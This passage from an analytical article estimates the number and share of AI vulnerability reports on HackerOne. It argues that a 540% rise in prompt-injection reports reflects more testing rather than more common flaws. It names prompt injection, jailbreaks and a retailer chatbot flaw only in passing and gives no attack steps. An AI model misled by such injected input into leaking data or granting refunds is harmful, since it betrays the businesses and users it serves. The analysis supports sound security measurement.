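HackerOne hasn't published a count of valid AI reports, but dividing the total bounties for AI flaws by an average bounty gives a rough number of paid ones. Knowles put that total at more than $2.1 million, or 2.6% of the $81 million that HackerOne's programs paid in the year to June 2025.

| Assumed average AI bounty | Basis | Paid AI reports | Share of 84,900 valid reports |
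|---|---|---|---|
| $2,180 | Twice the platform average | 960 | 1.1% |
| $1,090 | Platform average | 1,900 | 2.3% |
| $750 | 2024 AI payouts, raised by 42% | 2,800 | 3.3% |
| $545 | Half the platform average | 3,900 | 4.5% |

The $750 figure is based on payouts for AI reports. HackerOne's 2024 edition listed average payouts of $401 for AI safety reports and $689 for AI security reports. Safety reports made up 55% of the total, so the overall average was about $531. Rewards per valid AI report rose about 42% the following year, bringing the average to roughly $750. The periods don't match exactly, but the average payout for AI reports is a better starting point than the average for all flaws.

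Counting unpaid reports would raise these estimates. At $1,090 each, $81 million would cover about 74,300 reports, which leaves some 10,600 valid reports, or 12%, without a bounty. If AI reports went unpaid at the same rate, the estimate of 1,900 AI reports would rise to about 2,200. AI reports may go unpaid more often than others, for instance if many go to vulnerability disclosure programs. In a fairly extreme case, if half of valid AI reports earned nothing and the rest averaged half the usual bounty, there would be about 7,700 of them, or 9% of all valid reports.

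An estimate between 1% and 5% is therefore reasonable, and one above 10% is hard to defend. If the 2025 and 2026 editions are comparable, the share hardly changed the following year, because AI reports grew by about 4% and all valid reports by about 9%.

### Why a small share does not mean a rare flaw

HackerOne counted 13,197 valid reports of cross-site scripting in the same year, five to seven times the number of AI reports if those numbered 1,900 to 2,800. Researchers' attention differed by about as much. In HackerOne's survey, 96% worked on web applications and 19% on AI, a ratio of five to one. The gap in reports therefore may not mean that AI flaws are much rarer than cross-site scripting.

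Equal attention wouldn't have produced equal counts either. Web researchers look for many things besides cross-site scripting, and most people who test AI products also test websites. But readers should expect a gap of this size if the flaws were about equally easy to find and only the number of people looking differed. It would also appear if AI flaws were rarer but easier to find.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025), another version of the comparison of 264 AI vendors, places 103 of them (39%) in a "restrictive" group that either rejects AI reports or has no channel for them. Flaws in these vendors' products rarely become valid AI reports, so they are mostly missing from the count, however common they are.

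Vendors also find flaws themselves. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) examines valid security reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and for Firefox. Insiders filed 13,137 of Chromium's 25,358 reports (52%) and 4,229 of Firefox's 6,066 (70%). Counting only outside researchers' reports would have missed most of the reports on both browsers. AI developers test their own models too, but nobody has published a comparable breakdown for AI flaws.

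Other systems go untested altogether. Synack and the research firm Omdia found that enterprises test only about 32% of their attack surface, which is everything an attacker could try to reach. If recently added chatbots are less likely than older systems to be in that 32%, every count based on testing will underrepresent AI flaws.

*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by the security vendor TrendAI, gives a second estimate of the AI share. It found that 2,130 of the vulnerabilities that received a CVE number (an identifier in a public list of known flaws) in 2025 concerned AI, or 4.42% of the year's total. This is similar to the 1–5% from HackerOne's payments, but the two lists cover different things. TrendAI's categories include tools for building with language models and software for machine-learning hardware, while HackerOne's reports mostly concern its customers' own products.

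The growth rates are much further apart. TrendAI's CVE count rose 34.6% in 2025, while HackerOne's figure rose 210% in the year to June 2025. CVE counts also depend on how hard people look, so the lower rate isn't necessarily closer to the growth in flaws. Still, anyone who cites 210% as the rate at which AI vulnerabilities are increasing needs a reason for preferring it to 34.6%.

### The number of reports behind the 540%

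The growth factors cap prompt injection at 48% of valid AI reports in the base year (3.10 / 6.40), but the actual share was probably far lower. Crouse (2024), in *HackerOne*, an article for the technology site TechRepublic, lists the most common findings on AI assets in the 2024 edition:

- AI safety: 55%
- business logic errors: 30%
- prompt injection: 11%
- training data poisoning: 3%
- sensitive information disclosure: 3%

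The shares add up to 102%, perhaps because of rounding. If prompt injection also made up 11% of reports in the base year of the 2025 figures, its share rose from 11 of every 100 reports to about 70 of every 310, or 23%.

Combining these shares with the payment estimates gives a rough count. If programs accepted 1,900 to 2,800 AI reports in the year to June 2025, they had accepted about 600 to 900 the year before. Prompt injection reports then rose from roughly 70–100 to 440–640. If the average bounty was twice or half the platform's, the low end becomes a rise from about 35 to 220 and the high end a rise from about 140 to 880.

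These estimates depend on several assumptions, including that HackerOne's 2024 percentages describe valid reports. But they make it unlikely that the 540% increase was a rise from 1,000 reports to 6,400, because programs would then have paid an average of at most about $330 per report, even if they had accepted no other AI reports that year.

### Model-specific and conventional flaws under one label

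The number of AI reports includes flaws that aren't specific to models. HackerOne's AI security class covers "prompt injection, model manipulation, or exposed endpoints". An exposed endpoint might be a web address that lets anyone send requests to a company's model without logging in. The flaw would be the same if the address served a price list, and engineers would fix it the same way, by requiring a login.

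If, as estimated above, 35% of the AI reports in the 2025 edition concerned safety and 23% concerned prompt injection, the remaining 42% were other kinds of security reports. Some of those involved the model, such as model manipulation, and others were conventional. Business logic errors, 30% of the 2024 breakdown, could belong to either group, since a researcher might use that label for a chatbot that grants refunds it shouldn't.

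Even if all of the remaining 42% were conventional, model-specific flaws would still be more common, at 58%. But the furniture retailer's chatbot flaw is counted as prompt injection, although the engineers repaired an ordinary lookup function to fix it. If half of the prompt injection reports were likewise better described as conventional flaws, the conventional share would rise to about 53%. Which kind is more common therefore depends on how staff describe the cause of each flaw.

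The AI label also probably misses some conventional flaws in AI products. A researcher who finds cross-site scripting in a chat window may file it only as cross-site scripting. If 3% of the 13,197 cross-site scripting reports concerned chat windows, that would be about 400 reports, equal to about a fifth of the estimated 1,900 AI reports. Program rules have the opposite effect, because vendors exclude jailbreaks and harmful output far more often than unauthorized access to data. No one has published the size of either error, so readers can't assume they cancel out.

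### The share of programs with an accepted AI report

The count of 1,121 programs is more useful for estimating how widely AI flaws occur than for calculating growth. It includes every program that received at least one valid AI report. HackerOne had more than 1,950 customer programs that year, so at most 57% received such a report. About 500 of the 1,121 appear to be counted only because they received one, so the minimum is about 26%.

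That is the closest figure to prevalence in HackerOne's publications, but it differs in several ways. Its denominator includes organizations with no AI product. If only 1,200 of the 1,950 had one, 500 programs would be 42% of those 1,200. It combines every AI flaw, from a data leak to an offensive answer. It covers flaws researchers happened to find at any time during the year, whereas prevalence refers to a particular time. HackerOne's customers also chose to invite testing, so they may be more careful than other companies or have more complicated products.

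Valid reports count newly discovered flaws, but prevalence depends on how many flaws remain. Help Net Security reports that clients of the testing firm Cobalt resolve only 38.4% of serious findings in AI systems. Suppose researchers report 100 serious flaws one year and 60 the next, and companies fix 38% of each group in the year it is reported and none later. Valid reports fall 40%, but known, unfixed flaws rise from 62 to 99. On HackerOne, the backlog of open valid reports for all kinds of flaw rose 131% while annual valid reports rose only about 16%.

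Survey figures about incidents don't measure prevalence either. About one in five organizations in Cobalt's survey confirmed an AI-related security incident. The leading cause, at 44%, was employees using unapproved AI tools, which can happen at a company whose own products have no flaws.

### What the figures support

One confirmed report is enough, without a growth rate, to show that a flaw exists, provided it concerns a version that customers use. About half of the Firefox reports in the 2023 study and 40% of the Chromium reports with release information concerned development versions. Edgescan's *Prompt Injection Is the New SQL Injection*, a press release from a company that sells security testing, reports prompt injection on clients' live systems. It ranked among the ten most common critical and high-severity findings on internal systems. The ranking is based on the share of findings,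 so it doesn't indicate how many systems had the flaw.

Estimating prevalence requires a defined set of products. If 30 of 100 randomly sampled AI products had a flaw, the 95% confidence interval for prevalence would be about 21% to 39%. HackerOne's 84,900 reports can't support even an estimate this imprecise, because nobody chose the tested products at random. To measure change, testers would have to return to the same products each year, spend the same number of hours and use the same attacks. They would also need to run newer attacks separately, since a product that resists every old attack may still be vulnerable to a new one.

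The record would also have to include hours spent without finding anything. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) similarly recommends that publishers of reports on vulnerabilities discovered by language models disclose the number of runs and the cost of failed ones along with accepted findings, because a count of confirmed vulnerabilities doesn't show how much searching produced them.

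| Claim | Support in the published figures | Data that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection exists in products that people use | Strong: Edgescan found it on live systems, and programs on HackerOne accepted reports of it | None needed for the general claim; disclosed reports for a particular product |
| Programs are opening their scope to AI | Strong: programs with AI in scope doubled in two years | The number of such programs each year, under one definition |
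| Researchers are paying more attention to AI | Good: the share working on AI rose from 9% to 19%, and Synack's AI missions rose 120% | Hours tested, including hours without a finding |
| Prevalence is rising | Very weak: reports per program fell 16% or rose 61%, depending on the edition, and neither ratio isolates prevalence | A fixed panel of products, tested for the same hours with the same attacks each year |
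| Most AI products are affected | Weak: about 26% to 57% of HackerOne's programs accepted an AI report of some kind | A random sample of AI products, tested for one defined flaw |
| Model-specific flaws outnumber conventional ones | Undecided: the order changes with the way staff classify causes | The cause and the location of the fix for every valid report on an AI product, from programs that accept both kinds |

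Absolute counts from a fixed group of programs would help with several rows by replacing the estimates from bounty payments. Readers still couldn't work out prevalence from them unless HackerOne also published hours of testing.

A writer could report the 540% figure this way: "Organizations on HackerOne accepted 6.4 times as many reports of prompt injection in the year to June 2025 as in the year before. But more organizations had opened AI products to testing and more researchers were testing them, so the increase does not show that the flaw became more common."
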